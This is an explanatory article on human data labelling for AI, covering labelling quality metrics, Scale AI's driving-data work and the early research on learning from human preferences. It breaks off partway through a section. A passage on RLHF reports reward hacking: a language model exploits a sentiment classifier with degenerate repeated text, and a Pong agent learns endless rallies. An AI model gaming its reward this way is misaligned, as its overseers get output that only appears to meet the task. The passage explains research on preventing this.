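# Human data labelling for AI, from self-driving cars to chatbots

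## What data labelling is and how its quality is measured

Data labelling, or data annotation, is the work of attaching information to raw data so that a computer model can learn from it. A label may be a box around a car in a photograph, a transcript of a voice recording, or a choice between two answers from a chatbot. People paid to produce labels are labellers, though companies also call them annotators, raters, taskers, contributors or AI trainers. AI developers often buy labels from vendors, which recruit the workers, run the labelling software and sell the finished data. Scale AI, founded in 2016, is among the best-known vendors. Over a decade, its business has moved from labelling street scenes for self-driving cars to labelling chatbot answers.

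### Learning from labelled examples

The classic use of labels is supervised learning. A developer who wants a program to find pedestrians collects pictures, pays people to mark the pedestrians, and feeds the pictures into a model, which starts as a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers set more or less at random. The model computes a guess for every picture. The training software measures how far the guess is from the label and adjusts each number slightly in the direction that would have reduced the error. After enough rounds, the model can find pedestrians in new, unlabelled pictures. To check this, the developer keeps some of the labelled pictures out of training and tests the model on them. Bad labels can therefore introduce errors during training and cause correct answers to be counted as wrong during testing.

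Engineers call these reference labels "ground truth". Högberg, Johnson and Wagstaff (2026) point out in *Position* that remote sensing has used the term since the 1960s, and that one definition there is information measured at ground level rather than interpreted from data collected at a distance. Labelling nearly reverses that meaning, because the labeller interprets a picture of a street and has usually never stood there.

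Someone also has to decide what the possible labels are. Högberg and her co-authors describe a widely used dataset that sorts mushrooms into edible and poisonous, based on a field guide. Its makers grouped mushrooms of unknown edibility with the poisonous ones, which is safe for someone deciding what to eat, but they kept no record of which ones those were. In another case, researchers trained a model to sort the surface of Mars into 14 types of terrain and got 74% accuracy. When they regrouped the same pixels into five broader types and trained again, they got 92%. Labels aren't arbitrary, since a box around a bus can be plainly in the wrong place, but a model's accuracy is always measured against decisions that particular people made.

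### What raw text teaches a language model

Language models, the systems behind chatbots, begin their training without labellers. The developer gathers an enormous amount of text and trains the model to predict each next token, which may be a word or part of one. The correct answer is the token that comes next in the text, so the text itself provides the labels. Knowledge of grammar, facts, styles of argument and computer code all helps with the prediction, and the model learns a good deal about each.

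The product of this stage, a base model, continues text rather than answering a person. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, shows the difference with the prompt "The president of the united states in 2006 was". The base version of Meta's Llama 3.1 405B continues with George W. Bush, then moves on to the governor of Florida, an Arizona senator, a gambling law, a convention on plant varieties and calendar facts about 2009. Tülu 3 405B, which the Allen Institute for AI made by training the same base model further, names Bush, gives the dates of his two terms and stops.

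Both models' outputs included the fact, and the base model's output began with it. The further training taught the other model the form of a reply, including where to end it. *From Tokens To Agents* (2026), a guide for researchers, describes a second gap. Because base models are trained only to predict text, they indiscriminately reproduce the patterns in their training text, including misinformation and abuse.

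Developers have used two main kinds of human label to close these gaps. A demonstration is a model answer that a person writes for the language model to imitate, and training on demonstrations is called supervised fine-tuning. A preference comparison is a labeller's judgement of which of two or more answers is best. Developers can use many such judgements to train a separate scoring model, called the reward model. A base model has already been trained on a vast amount of human writing before labellers see any of its output, which is a reason for caution about crediting their paid work with making chatbots "sound human", as people sometimes do.

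### From the developer to the labeller

*Mapping the AI Supply Chain* (2026) places data vendors such as Scale AI and Mercor alongside chipmakers and cloud companies as suppliers to model developers such as OpenAI and Anthropic. Vendors usually reach labellers through a platform, a website where workers register, take tests and pick up tasks. Some vendors run their own platforms, as Scale AI does with Outlier. Its *Frequently asked questions* page lists writing prompts, ranking AI outputs and improving model answers among the work Outlier offers freelancers. *Data Work in Egypt* (2026) reports that some workers find work through call centres or start-ups, but most use global platforms such as Appen and ClickWorker, where they count as independent "work providers", not staff.

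Information gets lost along this chain. According to *Reimagining Data Work* (2026), small groups of researchers and AI practitioners write most of the categories and instructions, and large numbers of people then apply them separately. Those people may not know who the customer is. In *What the End of Amazon's MTurk Tells Us About Today's AI Race* (2026), an essay for In These Times, Krista Pawloski, who began labelling in 2008, recalls spending a day saying "Hey Google" into a microphone 72 times. The client had used a pseudonym, but Pawloski felt fairly sure who it was.

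In a project where labellers compare chatbot answers, for example, the developer and the vendor first agree on instructions, which Lambert describes as intricate documents full of corner cases and priorities. They might have to decide whether a short correct answer beats a fuller one with a small mistake. Labellers then take a qualification test. Outlier shows contributors only projects that match the skills they have proved in its screenings.

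Once labelling starts, a reviewer checks the results and corrects or returns the faulty ones. The reviewer used to be a more experienced labeller but may now be software. Scale AI's *How We Engineer World-Class Data at Scale* describes a system in which AI agents check each annotation against the project's rules and human experts handle the edge cases. In an audit, someone then checks a sample of the work that passed review to estimate how many errors remain.

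Delivery is usually spread over weeks. Lambert describes an example contract for preference comparisons worth about $500,000, which is at the smaller end of the market. The data arrives in weekly batches over six weeks. The first weeks are spent mostly on calibration, and the buyer expects to discard a larger share of the early batches. By week four or five the data should be visibly improving the model, but it doesn't always. Lambert thinks millions of dollars' worth of such data probably never reaches a finished model.

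### Mechanical Turk and ImageNet

Before specialised vendors took over much of this work, researchers could hire labellers more or less directly. Amazon launched Mechanical Turk in 2005 as a marketplace for jobs that computers could not do, and advertised it as a way to break a large project into "microtasks" for workers around the world. Many of these tasks paid a few cents. The name comes from an 18th-century chess machine with a human player hidden inside. Amazon's documentation put the workforce at more than 500,000 people in 190 countries, but The Next Web's *Amazon is closing Mechanical Turk, the human workforce it sold as AI* notes that this count is not recent.

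The best-known dataset to come out of it is ImageNet, a large collection of photographs labelled with English nouns. Its makers collected pictures from search engines, showed them to workers with a definition of the noun, and asked whether each picture showed what the noun described. About 49,000 workers from 167 countries did this over several years, according to the textbook *Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021). An annual image recognition contest that began in 2010 was based on 1,000 of the categories, with some 1.2 million training pictures.

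Amazon shut Mechanical Turk on 30 September 2026, after workers and clients had been leaving for years. The Next Web cites a 2023 study from Switzerland which found that up to 46% of the workers were using AI models to do their tasks. Clients could therefore no longer be sure that the work they received reflected human judgement.

### Gold tasks and majority votes

A buyer can check the quality of labels with gold tasks, which are items that already have trustworthy answers, often from experts, and are mixed unannounced into the work. Only a few items can be checked this way, because a buyer who had the right answer for every item would not need to pay for labels. *LSUN* (2015), which built a large image dataset, gave Mechanical Turk workers batches of 205 pictures with a question such as whether the picture showed a kitchen. Of these, 150 were real work and 55, more than a quarter, were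 for quality control. The software set every answer to "No" until the worker changed it, so someone could produce a full set of labels by holding down the arrow key. Including a few pictures known to show kitchens was enough to expose this.

Gold tasks measure quality only for work that resembles them. Scale AI, which calls them evaluation tasks, tells customers that scores clustering around 90% may mean the instructions are clear and the data fairly easy. If audits of the real work don't match those scores, the customer may need harder gold tasks. Researchers who spoke to Harvey, Koenecke and Kizilcec for *Data Annotation as Measurement* (2026) similarly complained that gold tasks miss the same problems every time if they don't represent the full range of the data.

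The other common safeguard is to give each item to several labellers and keep the majority's answer. If each labeller is right 80% of the time and their mistakes are independent, a majority of three is right about 90% of the time and a majority of five about 94%. These figures don't hold if labellers tend to make the same mistakes, because those who share a misreading can outvote someone who is right.

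Items that are harder to label need more votes. The ImageNet team found that five people might be needed to decide whether a picture showed a Burmese cat, but far fewer to decide whether it showed a cat. According to *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge* (2014), the team therefore collected at least ten votes on each of a sample of pictures in every category and used them to estimate how reliable each pattern of votes was. They then collected votes on each remaining picture until it reached a set level of confidence. A separate group of people rechecked pictures from across the collection and found that 99.7% of the labels were correct.

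Voting doesn't suit every labelling task. Drawing a tight box around an object takes much longer than answering a multiple-choice question, so paying five people to draw the same box is wasteful. The ImageNet team instead had one worker draw each box, a second check it, and a third check that every object had one. The team also mixed gold tasks, which have known answers, into the checks.

### Cohen's kappa

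Repeated labelling also yields a measure of quality that needs no right answers at all, which is how far the labellers agree with each other. The name for this is inter-annotator agreement. The raw percentage flatters, because two people who tossed coins would agree on half of all two-way choices. In 1960 the psychologist Jacob Cohen proposed a correction, now called Cohen's kappa:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

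The numerator is how much the labellers' agreement exceeded chance, and the denominator is the most it could have exceeded chance. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, 0 means the agreement expected by chance, and a negative value means less agreement than chance.

Suppose two labellers each judge the same 100 pairs of chatbot answers and say whether answer A or answer B is better.

| | Second labeller chooses A | Second labeller chooses B | Total |
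|---|---|---|---|
| First labeller chooses A | 45 | 15 | 60 |
| First labeller chooses B | 15 | 25 | 40 |
| Total | 60 | 40 | 100 |

The two labellers agree on 45 + 25 = 70 of the 100 pairs, so observed agreement is 0.70. Chance agreement is how often they would agree if each picked A and B at the same rates as before but without reading. Each picks A 60% of the time, so both would pick A in 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.36 of cases and both would pick B in 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.16, which gives a chance agreement of 0.52. Kappa is (0.70 − 0.52) / (1 − 0.52) = 0.18 / 0.48 = 0.375, which means their agreement is a little over a third of the way from chance to perfect.

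Kappa's correction for chance agreement is larger when labellers choose one answer much more often than the other. If each labeller chooses A in 90 out of 100 pairs and they agree on 82 pairs, the agreement expected by chance is (0.9 × 0.9) + (0.1 × 0.1) = 0.82, so kappa is zero.

There is no agreed threshold for an acceptable kappa. Harvey and colleagues cite a count of 22 published measures of agreement, many of them mathematically equivalent, and every one has been criticised for unrealistic assumptions. A low score is also hard to interpret without looking at the items. The labellers may have been careless, the instructions vague or the photograph too blurred to judge, or the question may be one on which people's values differ. Retraining the labellers helps only with carelessness. Harvey and colleagues point to research in which managers nonetheless treated low agreement as error, rejected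 the work and refused to pay for it.

A high kappa score can also mislead, because two labellers who give the same wrong label still count as agreeing. *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks* (2021) describes an ImageNet picture labelled "tick". An algorithm had flagged the label as suspect and proposed "scorpion". Mechanical Turk workers, who could also answer "both" or "neither", got it wrong. The animal is a camel spider, so the correct answer was "neither".

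Trying to raise agreement can change what a team measures. One researcher told Harvey and colleagues about a project to mark gender stereotypes in trial transcripts, including references to a woman's sexual behaviour. Because lawyers and witnesses constantly interrupt each other, the team could not tell whether to mark an interrupted exchange once or three times. They chose larger units of text because that would raise agreement. The team therefore counted a remark the jury had heard three times as one, although the researcher said that repetition is part of what gives such a remark its force.

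## Labelling camera and lidar data for self-driving cars, 2016 to 2020

Alexandr Wang and Lucy Guo launched Scale AI in the summer of 2016 as a general service for sending tasks to human contractors, with no particular focus on cars. Customers used an application programming interface (API), a channel through which one program can send requests to another. With one line of code, their software could submit a job and get the result back. Y Combinator's *Scale is an API for human labor* (2016), an interview with the founders by the start-up programme that backed them, gives data extraction, phone calls and categorisation as example tasks but doesn't mention driving.

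Scale's founders pitched it as an alternative to Amazon's Mechanical Turk. Wang told Y Combinator that 40% of the Mechanical Turk marketplace was spam because nobody vetted the workers, so customers had to rely on majority votes. Scale would vet its own contractors and return one reliable answer within minutes. Wang also expected to eventually automate 90% of requests using customers' data, and to leave ambiguous cases to people.

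Wang and Guo tell different stories about where the idea for Scale came from. In *Better AI Through Better Data* (2022), a talk recorded by Stanford eCorner, Wang describes planning, in a student room at MIT, to put a camera inside the fridge to catch roommates stealing food. Wang gave up within two hours on realising how many pictures it would take to train the system. In *Interview with Lucy Guo the COO and Co-Founder of Scale!*, Guo tells the interviewer, Sonny, that they joined Y Combinator with an app for booking doctors, spent all their time phoning surgeries, and wished there were an API for human work. Guo's story fits the first product better, since the company started by making phone calls, which would not have solved a shortage of training pictures.

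Scale took about a year to narrow its focus from a general service to self-driving cars. Product Hunt's *Scale* page lists the launch of the general service in June 2016, image recognition that September, audio transcription in December, training data for self-driving cars in June 2017 and a 3D version in February 2018. Wang later explained on a podcast, No Priors' *With Scale AI CEO Alexandr Wang*, that Scale chose self-driving cars because the start-up Cruise had found a buyer while Scale was going through Y Combinator, a wave of investment was starting, and young companies are told to focus. According to Index Ventures' *Scale AI*, a profile by one of the company's investors, the team found customers by walking from booth to booth at a computer vision conference with a demo on a laptop.

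By August 2018 Scale AI listed Cruise, Lyft, Zoox and nuTonomy as partners and said it had labelled more than 200,000 miles of driving data. A year later Bloomberg Businessweek added Waymo and Uber to the list and reported that Scale had about 100 employees at its San Francisco headquarters and about 30,000 contract workers elsewhere. Many of the contract workers used Remotasks, a Scale platform whose pay later drew criticism. Investors were about to value the company at around $1 billion, up from $90 million the year before. Self-driving developers needed labels years before they could charge passengers. The Information pointed out that Scale already had revenue while nearly all of these developers were in early testing.

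Scale's many competitors included Samasource, Appen, the Indian company Playment, and Mighty AI, which Uber bought in June 2019. The chief executive of another competitor, Hive, told Bloomberg Businessweek that there wasn't much difference between the companies.

### Why driving needed so many labels

Some AI systems get free labels from their users' clicks. A click on a search result or a video shows what interests the user, and Wang calls these clicks "natural labels" in the Stanford eCorner talk. Most industries have no equivalent. A car's camera may record a cyclist, but the recording doesn't mark which part of the picture the cyclist occupies, so a person has to mark it.

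Outlining every object in a single photo by hand took between 10 minutes and a couple of hours, Bloomberg Businessweek reported. A camera that takes 12 pictures a second produces 43,200 in an hour. Labelling them at ten minutes each would take 7,200 hours, and a self-driving car has several cameras. Developers therefore had to choose which moments were worth paying to label.

Developers needed labels from more than a few typical streets, because much of what matters on a road is rare. *nuScenes* (Caesar, Bankiti and colleagues, 2019) describes a public dataset of driving in Boston and Singapore in which the most common class of object has about 10,000 times as many labels as the least common. The paper also reports tests of three detectors, programs that find objects in sensor data, on a validation set of scenes kept out of training. On the night-time scenes, a detector that used lidar, which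 measures distance with laser pulses, scored 36% lower than on the full set, and two that used only cameras scored 55% and 58% lower. Darkness probably wasn't the only cause, since the night scenes contained few objects and were harder to label. Still, developers who wanted a car to drive at night could not count on daytime labels.

The work could also continue indefinitely, because any failure on the road could lead to a new labelling order. In Digital Journal's *Autonomous vehicles are being trained to “see” faster*, Wang said that some customers had automated the whole process. When a test car had a disengagement, meaning that it dropped out of self-driving mode, its data went straight to Scale for labelling, and the returned labels triggered another round of training.

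### Boxes, outlines and tracks

The simplest job is drawing two-dimensional boxes. A labeller looks at a photo, picks a class such as "car", and drags a rectangle until its sides touch the edges of the object. The software stores the class and the corner positions. This is quick, but a rectangle around a person with outstretched arms is mostly background, and it gives only a rough idea of how far away the person is.

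Even with driving data, labellers need rules they couldn't work out from common sense. *AutoExpert* (Ma, Hua and Kong, 2025) gives an example from the nuScenes instructions, under which a bicycle includes its rider, if it has one, because the two move together and a car must avoid both. A box around the bicycle alone would be wrong, even if it fit the bicycle perfectly.

Semantic segmentation replaces boxes with outlines. The labeller traces the border of each region, and the software gives every pixel inside it a class such as road, pavement, building or car. This suits things that don't fit neatly in a box, like a road surface that runs to the horizon. A stricter version, instance segmentation, also separates objects of the same class, so that two overlapping parked cars don't merge into one region. Tracing takes much longer than dragging a rectangle, especially around bicycles, trees and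 crowds.

Lidar adds depth. Each returning laser pulse gives the position of one point, and together the points form a cloud that a labeller can rotate on screen and inspect from above or from the side. The labeller places a three-dimensional box, or cuboid, around an object's points, pulls its faces in until they fit, and turns it to match the direction the object is facing.

Lidar data is hard to label because most of each object is missing. A laser strikes only the surfaces facing it, so a nearby car may appear as two sides of a box, and a distant one as a handful of points. The labeller has to fill in the rest from knowing how big cars usually are. Some points seem to belong to a car but come from the scene behind its windows or from a fence in front of it, as Ma and colleagues show. Liu, Qian and colleagues (2022) note in *Multimodal Transformer for Automatic 3D Annotation and Object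 Detection* that a pedestrian can look much like a traffic light post because point clouds have no colour.

Labellers work with the photo and the point cloud side by side. Engineers measure exactly where each sensor sits on the car, so the software can project a cuboid from the point cloud onto the photo, where the labeller can check whether it fits. The industry calls this sensor fusion, and Scale began offering it in February 2018. Wang, who was promoting the product, told Digital Journal that no one else could handle it fully in 3D.

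In tracking, labellers follow an object with a cuboid across successive frames. A car should have the same identity number in every frame where it appears, even if a bus hides it for a while in between. The labeller can place the cuboid in some frames, let the software fill in its position in the others, then correct the frames where the car braked or turned. Developers can use a track, unlike a single cuboid, to work out an object's speed and train a model to predict where it will go next.

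### nuScenes

Most commercial driving labels are private, but Scale also labelled nuScenes, a public dataset. To make it, the self-driving company nuTonomy fitted two small electric Renaults with six cameras, five radars and a lidar each, and drove them around Boston and Singapore. Its staff picked 1,000 scenes of 20 seconds each from 15 hours of recordings. They looked for busy junctions, construction sites, ambulances, jaywalkers and other situations that might be difficult for a self-driving car.

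Scale's labellers worked on two moments per second, called keyframes, which came to 40 per scene and 40,000 in all. In each keyframe, they marked every object from 23 classes that at least one lidar or radar point had hit. They produced about 1.4 million cuboids, an average of 35 per keyframe, including 20 vehicles and seven pedestrians.

Each cuboid consists of seven numbers: three for the position of its centre (x, y and z), three for its width, length and height, and one for its yaw, the angle at which it faces. Labellers also recorded the object's class and attributes, such as whether a car was parked, whether a pedestrian was sitting or standing, and how much of the object was visible.

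Caesar and colleagues labelled two keyframes a second, and found in a preliminary analysis that software could reliably fill in the positions between them, up to 10 or 20 times a second. Waymo labelled its own public dataset, also from 2019, at 10 frames a second. It contained 12 million cuboids from around 5.5 hours of driving, about as much driving as in Caesar and colleagues' dataset. A stationary car can account for hundreds of cuboids, so the number of cuboids in a dataset is a poor guide to how much of the world it covers.

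To protect privacy, nuTonomy had to blur faces and number plates in 1.4 million camera images. Finding them by hand would have been slower and too expensive, so the team used existing detection models, set to catch nearly every face and plate. It then discarded detections that didn't overlap with a person or vehicle that human labellers had marked with a cuboid.

When nuTonomy turned nuScenes into a public contest for detectors, it merged similar classes and removed any with fewer than 10,000 labels, which left ten. The removed classes included rare objects such as wheelchairs, pushchairs, animals and ambulances. Developers could still train on the labels people had made for these objects, but a detector could top the rankings without recognising any of them.

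### Intersection over union

To score a detector, someone has to decide when its box is close enough to the labeller's. The usual measure is intersection over union, or IoU:

IoU = area that both boxes cover / total area that the two boxes cover together

Two identical boxes score 1, and two that don't overlap score 0. For cuboids the calculation uses volume, but if the tops and bottoms of both boxes are level with each other, using their areas as seen from above gives the same score.

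Suppose a labeller has drawn a car 4 metres long and 2 metres wide, and the detector's box is the right size but half a metre too far forward. The boxes overlap for 3.5 of the 4 metres, so the intersection is 3.5 × 2 = 7 square metres. Each box covers 8 square metres, and adding them together counts the overlap twice, so the union is 8 + 8 − 7 = 9 square metres. The score is 7/9, or 0.78. The table shows the same calculation for other boxes that are half a metre out of place.

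| Object, seen from above | Error | Intersection | Union | IoU | Score needed in KITTI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Car, 4 × 2 m | 0.5 m lengthways | 7 m² | 9 m² | 0.78 | 0.7 |
| Car, 4 × 2 m | 0.5 m sideways | 6 m² | 10 m² | 0.60 | 0.7 |
| Pedestrian, 0.6 × 0.6 m | 0.5 m sideways | 0.06 m² | 0.66 m² | 0.09 | 0.5 |

The last column comes from KITTI, an influential driving dataset from 2012. Under its rules, a detector has found a car if its box is half a metre off lengthways, but has missed it if the box is half a metre off sideways. That error is far too large for a pedestrian, whose box can be no more than 20 centimetres out. At 60 centimetres the score falls to zero, the same as for a box on the other side of the street.

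This was a particular problem for detectors that use only cameras, because they estimate direction well but distance poorly. When Caesar and colleagues scored several of them by IoU, all got zero for pedestrians and bicycles, so the scores couldn't show which was best. nuScenes instead measures the distance on the ground between the centres of the two boxes. It checks for a match at limits of 0.5, 1, 2 and 4 metres and averages the results. The pedestrian in the table would easily count as a match at 1 metre and above.

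The choice of measure affected which kind of sensor seemed better. On bicycles, a camera-only detector called MonoDIS scored higher than both lidar detectors in the comparison when measured by centre distance, but not when measured by IoU. The camera had the advantage on centre distance because few laser pulses hit something as thin as a bicycle, while a camera picks it up easily.

Centre distance is a loose measure, however. Four metres is more than the width of most traffic lanes, so a detector can earn some credit for a cyclist it has placed in the wrong lane. nuScenes compensates by reporting errors in position, size, heading, speed and attributes separately. These errors determine half of a detector's overall score, and the other half depends on whether it found the objects at all.

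### Objects that nobody labelled

Neither measure works if the labeller never drew a box around an object. A detector that correctly finds an unlabelled truck is penalised for a false alarm, and a model trained on the same scene learns to treat the truck as background.

Kang, Arechiga and colleagues (2022), in *Finding Label and Model Errors in Perception Data With Learned Observation Assertions*, looked for labelling errors, such as missed vehicles, in two sets of driving data, a public one from Lyft and one belonging to the research organisation where some of the team worked. Leading commercial vendors, which they did not name, had labelled and checked both. The team searched the 46 scenes in Lyft's validation set by hand and found errors in 32. Some of the unlabelled vehicles were moving and within about 20 metres of the self-driving car.

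The 70% figure is the share of scenes with at least one error, not the share of objects. A scene may contain hundreds of boxes, and one error is enough for it to be counted. But the errors weren't isolated, as there were so many that the team gave up counting them box by box.

Checking everything by hand costs too much for routine use, so the team built a system called Fixy to direct auditors to likely errors. Fixy first runs a detector over the lidar data and pairs the detector's boxes with the labellers' boxes wherever they overlap enough. It then links boxes from one frame to the next into tracks. It has already learned from existing labels what is normal, such as how large trucks are and how fast they move. If a track has a plausible size and speed but no human label anywhere along it, Fixy ranks it high on a list of likely omissions. Boxes that flicker or change size from frame to frame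 rank lower, because they are probably false detections.

Fixy's top ten suggestions included a real error in each of the 32 faulty Lyft scenes. Overall, 69% of the top-ten suggestions were real errors, compared with 32% to 39% for an earlier method using hand-written rules. To find out how much Fixy missed, the team exhaustively checked one 15-second scene from the internal dataset. Labellers had missed 24 objects entirely, and Fixy found 18 of them, a good result from a very small test. Fixy also depends on its detector, so it can't find an object that both the labeller and the detector missed.

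One of its finds was a motorcycle close to the car that both the vendor's labellers and the organisation's own auditors had missed. Other vehicles hid it for all but a fraction of a second. When the team looked for objects that labellers had marked in some frames and forgotten in others, they found only one. Labellers almost always labelled an object throughout once they had noticed it. The errors came from not noticing objects, so drawing boxes more carefully would not have prevented them.

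### Pre-labelling and automatic labelling

Vendors were already speeding up the drawing with pre-labelling, in which a model proposes boxes or outlines and people correct them. In Scale's version, as Bloomberg Businessweek described it in 2019, software labelled most of the objects in an image and passed it to a worker for review. If the software had missed a car, the worker could click once in the middle of the car and the software would trace its outline. Wang said tasks that used to take hours now took a couple of minutes.

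That figure comes from the person selling the service, but a change in that direction is believable, and it altered the job. A labeller who once drew 30 boxes now checked 30 and moved four. The hardest errors to catch in such a review are probably objects the model has missed, because a missing box, unlike a crooked one, isn't visible on the screen. The Fixy audit suggests that people were prone to missing objects too.

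Automatic labelling goes further and drops the human check on most of the data. Liu and colleagues tested a partly automatic version in 2022. People drew flat rectangles around cars in photos, which takes little work, and a model turned each rectangle into a cuboid using the lidar points behind it. The model needed only 500 frames of hand-drawn cuboids for training. A detector trained on the model's cuboids reached 99.62% of the accuracy it had with full human labels, so people could have skipped nearly all of the 3D drawing for this task. They still had to find every car and draw the rectangle, and the test covered only cars in the KITTI dataset.

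In 2025, Ma and colleagues set a harder test by giving software roughly what a new labeller gets: written definitions of 18 classes and a few example pictures of each, with no cuboids to copy. Their system finds objects in the photos, collects the lidar points that line up with each one, uses a general AI model to estimate the object's size and heading, and then searches for the position where a cuboid of that size fits best. On nuScenes data it scored 25.4 out of 100 for detection, using the centre-distance measure. The winner of the 2019 nuScenes contest, which was trained on Scale's human labels, scored 52.8. The gap is wide, but it is only a rough guide because the contest had ten classes and used different test scenes.

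The human labels in this study also contained errors. The team had to relabel part of PandaSet, a second driving dataset, because many of its cuboids were placed where the photos showed no object.

In 2025, Ma and colleagues still described hiring ordinary people and giving them written instructions as the standard way to label data at scale. Their system and the one from 2022 suggest that software could do most of the drawing for common objects with a familiar shape once people had labelled some examples. It did much worse with only the written instructions, which cover pushchairs and wheelchairs as well as cars. Outsiders can't easily judge how many boxes people still draw for car companies in 2026, because developers label most of their data in private and the research relies on a few public datasets.

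## The first experiments in training language models on human comparisons, 2017 to 2020

A labeller who draws a box around a car supplies the right answer, and training pushes the model towards it. But hundreds of different summaries of the same text might all be good. Between 2017 and 2020, researchers at OpenAI and Google's DeepMind developed a method in which labellers only had to say which of several outputs was best. It became known as reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF.

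### Why researchers asked for comparisons

In reinforcement learning, a program tries something, receives a numerical reward, and adjusts itself to earn a higher one. In a video game, the score can serve as the reward. For most other tasks, someone has to write a rule that calculates it. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) explained why such rules tend to go wrong, using the example of training a robot to scramble an egg. An engineer would have to define a well-scrambled egg in terms of the robot's sensor readings. A simple definition might be roughly right, but the robot could often satisfy it without making eggs a person would want to eat.

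Rules for judging text have the same weakness. ROUGE, a standard rule for summaries, counts the words and phrases that a summary shares with one written by a person. In *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020) checked how often the summary that ROUGE scored higher was also the one their labellers preferred. The two matched about 57% of the time when both summaries came from conventionally trained models, but only about 50% of the time, no better than chance, when both came from the team's best models.

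Developers could instead collect demonstrations and train the model to imitate them. But people can recognise some behaviour that they can't demonstrate, such as how to move a simulated robot with dozens of joints and an inhuman body. Imitation also copies the demonstrators' mistakes and gives no special weight to serious ones, so inventing a fact may count for no more than choosing a different synonym. In *Learning to summarize with human feedback*, a shorter account of the 2020 work, the OpenAI team wrote that it usually wanted models to give high-quality answers rather than imitate humans.

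Reinforcement learning may need thousands of hours of practice, far more than anyone can watch and grade. Christiano and colleagues therefore trained a reward model to predict a person's judgements and used it for most of the grading.

They asked people for comparisons because they found it much easier to get consistent comparisons than consistent scores. OpenAI had the same difficulty with text. In *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019) first asked labellers for scores from 1 to 10. Two good labellers often used the scale differently, and their standards drifted as the model changed. If most scores were 7s and 8s, a careless worker could also pass the quality checks with a simple strategy.

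### A backflip from 900 comparisons

In most of the 2017 experiments, contractors read a task description of one or two sentences and then watched pairs of video clips, each one or two seconds long. They chose the better clip, called a tie, or said they couldn't compare the two. Each choice took three to five seconds on average. A program trained with 700 choices per task did nearly as well on a set of simulated robotics tasks as one trained on the true reward.

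The team then tried to train behaviour that nobody had a reward rule for. A simulated one-legged robot learned to do backflips, landing upright each time, from 900 comparisons that the researchers made themselves in less than an hour. The team estimated that 5,000 comparisons would cost about $36 at the US minimum wage, compared with about $25 for the computing.

Christiano and colleagues concluded that people should keep giving feedback while the program learns. In one test, they collected comparisons for the video game Pong only at the start of training. The reward model learned from clips of early, clumsy play and captured only part of what makes good play. As a result, the program sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score them, and played endless rallies.

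### The Bradley-Terry model

A reward model has to give each output a score, but labellers only supply choices. The link between the two is a formula that the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952:

P(A preferred to B) = e^(score of A) / (e^(score of A) + e^(score of B))

Here P is the probability that a labeller chooses A, and e is about 2.718. Dividing the top and bottom by e^(score of A) gives 1 / (1 + e^−(score of A − score of B)), so P depends only on the difference between the scores. Similarly, the gap between two chess players' ratings gives the odds that one will beat the other.

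To train the reward model, the software needs a measure of how wrong its prediction was. This is the loss:

loss = −ln(probability that the model gave to the labeller's choice)

Suppose the reward model gives answer A a score of 1.2 and answer B a score of 0.2. The difference is 1, so the predicted chance that the labeller will choose A is 1 / (1 + e^−1) = 0.73. If the labeller chooses A, the loss is −ln 0.73 = 0.31. If the labeller chooses B, to which the model gave a probability of 0.27, the loss is −ln 0.27 = 1.31.

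The software then adjusts the model to reduce the loss. If the labeller chose A, it slightly widens the gap between the scores, and if the labeller chose B, it narrows the gap. The strength of the adjustment is one minus the probability the model gave to the labeller's choice. This is 0.27 when the labeller confirms the prediction and 0.73 when the labeller contradicts it, so surprising labels change the scores more.

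Disagreement between labellers is useful here. If 73% of them prefer A to B, the average loss is lowest when A's score is about 1 higher than B's. If 99% prefer A, the best gap is about 4.6. A majority vote would record both cases as a win for A.

Only the differences between scores matter, so adding 10 to every score would change nothing. Stiennon and colleagues set the zero point at the average score of the human-written summaries in their data.

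The formula also overestimates how reliable labellers are. When two scores differ by 5, it puts the chance of a "wrong" choice at 0.7%, but people misread instructions and press the wrong key even when the better answer is obvious. Christiano and colleagues allowed for this by assuming that people choose at random 10% of the time, which caps the predicted probability of any choice at 95%. Random errors are easier to deal with because they tend to cancel out. *B-Pref* (2021), which introduced a set of tests for this kind of learning, points out that the usual formula does not account for systematic bias. If labellers consistently favour something for a bad reason, the reward model will learn to give it high scores.

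### Training the language model without letting it drift

Ziegler and colleagues applied the method to text, starting with GPT-2, a language model that OpenAI had already trained on web pages. For each prompt, the model wrote four outputs and a labeller picked the best. With four options, the denominator of the Bradley-Terry formula has four terms instead of two. Offering four also made better use of the labeller's time, since they had to read a long article only once whether they were comparing two summaries or four.

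The reward model began as a copy of the language model, so it kept what the original had learned about language, but a new final layer produced one number instead of predicting the next token. After training the reward model on the labels, the team used it to train the language model. The language model wrote an output, the reward model scored it, and the software adjusted the language model to make high-scoring outputs more likely. Each run repeated this about two million times. The largest set of human labels contained 60,000 choices, so labellers never saw most of the text on which the language model trained.

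A model trained to maximise a score in this way will learn to exploit flaws in that score. The team showed this by replacing human judgement with a program trained on Amazon reviews to tell positive text from negative. Without constraints, the language model continued every story with strings such as "These These These sound flowed instantly easily easily easily!" The program gave this output a 99.97% probability of being positive.

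To prevent this, the team subtracted a penalty for drifting away from the original model:

training reward = score − β × ln(probability under the new model / probability under the original)

Both probabilities are for the whole output, given the prompt. The developer chooses β (beta), which sets how strict the penalty is. If β is 0.05 and the new model is 20 times as likely as the original to write an output, the penalty is 0.05 × ln 20, or 0.15 points. If the logarithm reached 250, because the original would practically never have written the output, the penalty would be 12.5 points, enough to cancel almost any gain in score.

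The average value of that logarithm is the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution is from another. It was 14 in the larger of the two final models that Stiennon and colleagues trained, which made a typical summary about a million times more likely than before. Since the model's summaries were about 45 tokens long, each token was only about 1.4 times as likely on average.

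The penalty keeps the outputs close to the kind of text that labellers judged, where the reward model's scores are most reliable. It also discourages the model from giving the same answer to everything. In their experiments on style, Ziegler and colleagues asked labellers only which continuation of a story was happiest or most vivid, and relied on the penalty to keep the text sensible and on topic. The fluency came from the original model's training on human writing, and the labellers' choices changed only the mood or level of detail of the text.

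### The summariser that copied

Scale AI supplied the labels for the 2019 work through the kind of service it had first sold in 2016. OpenAI's software sent Scale a prompt and four outputs, and Scale's software returned a number from 0 to 3 indicating which output the labeller had chosen.

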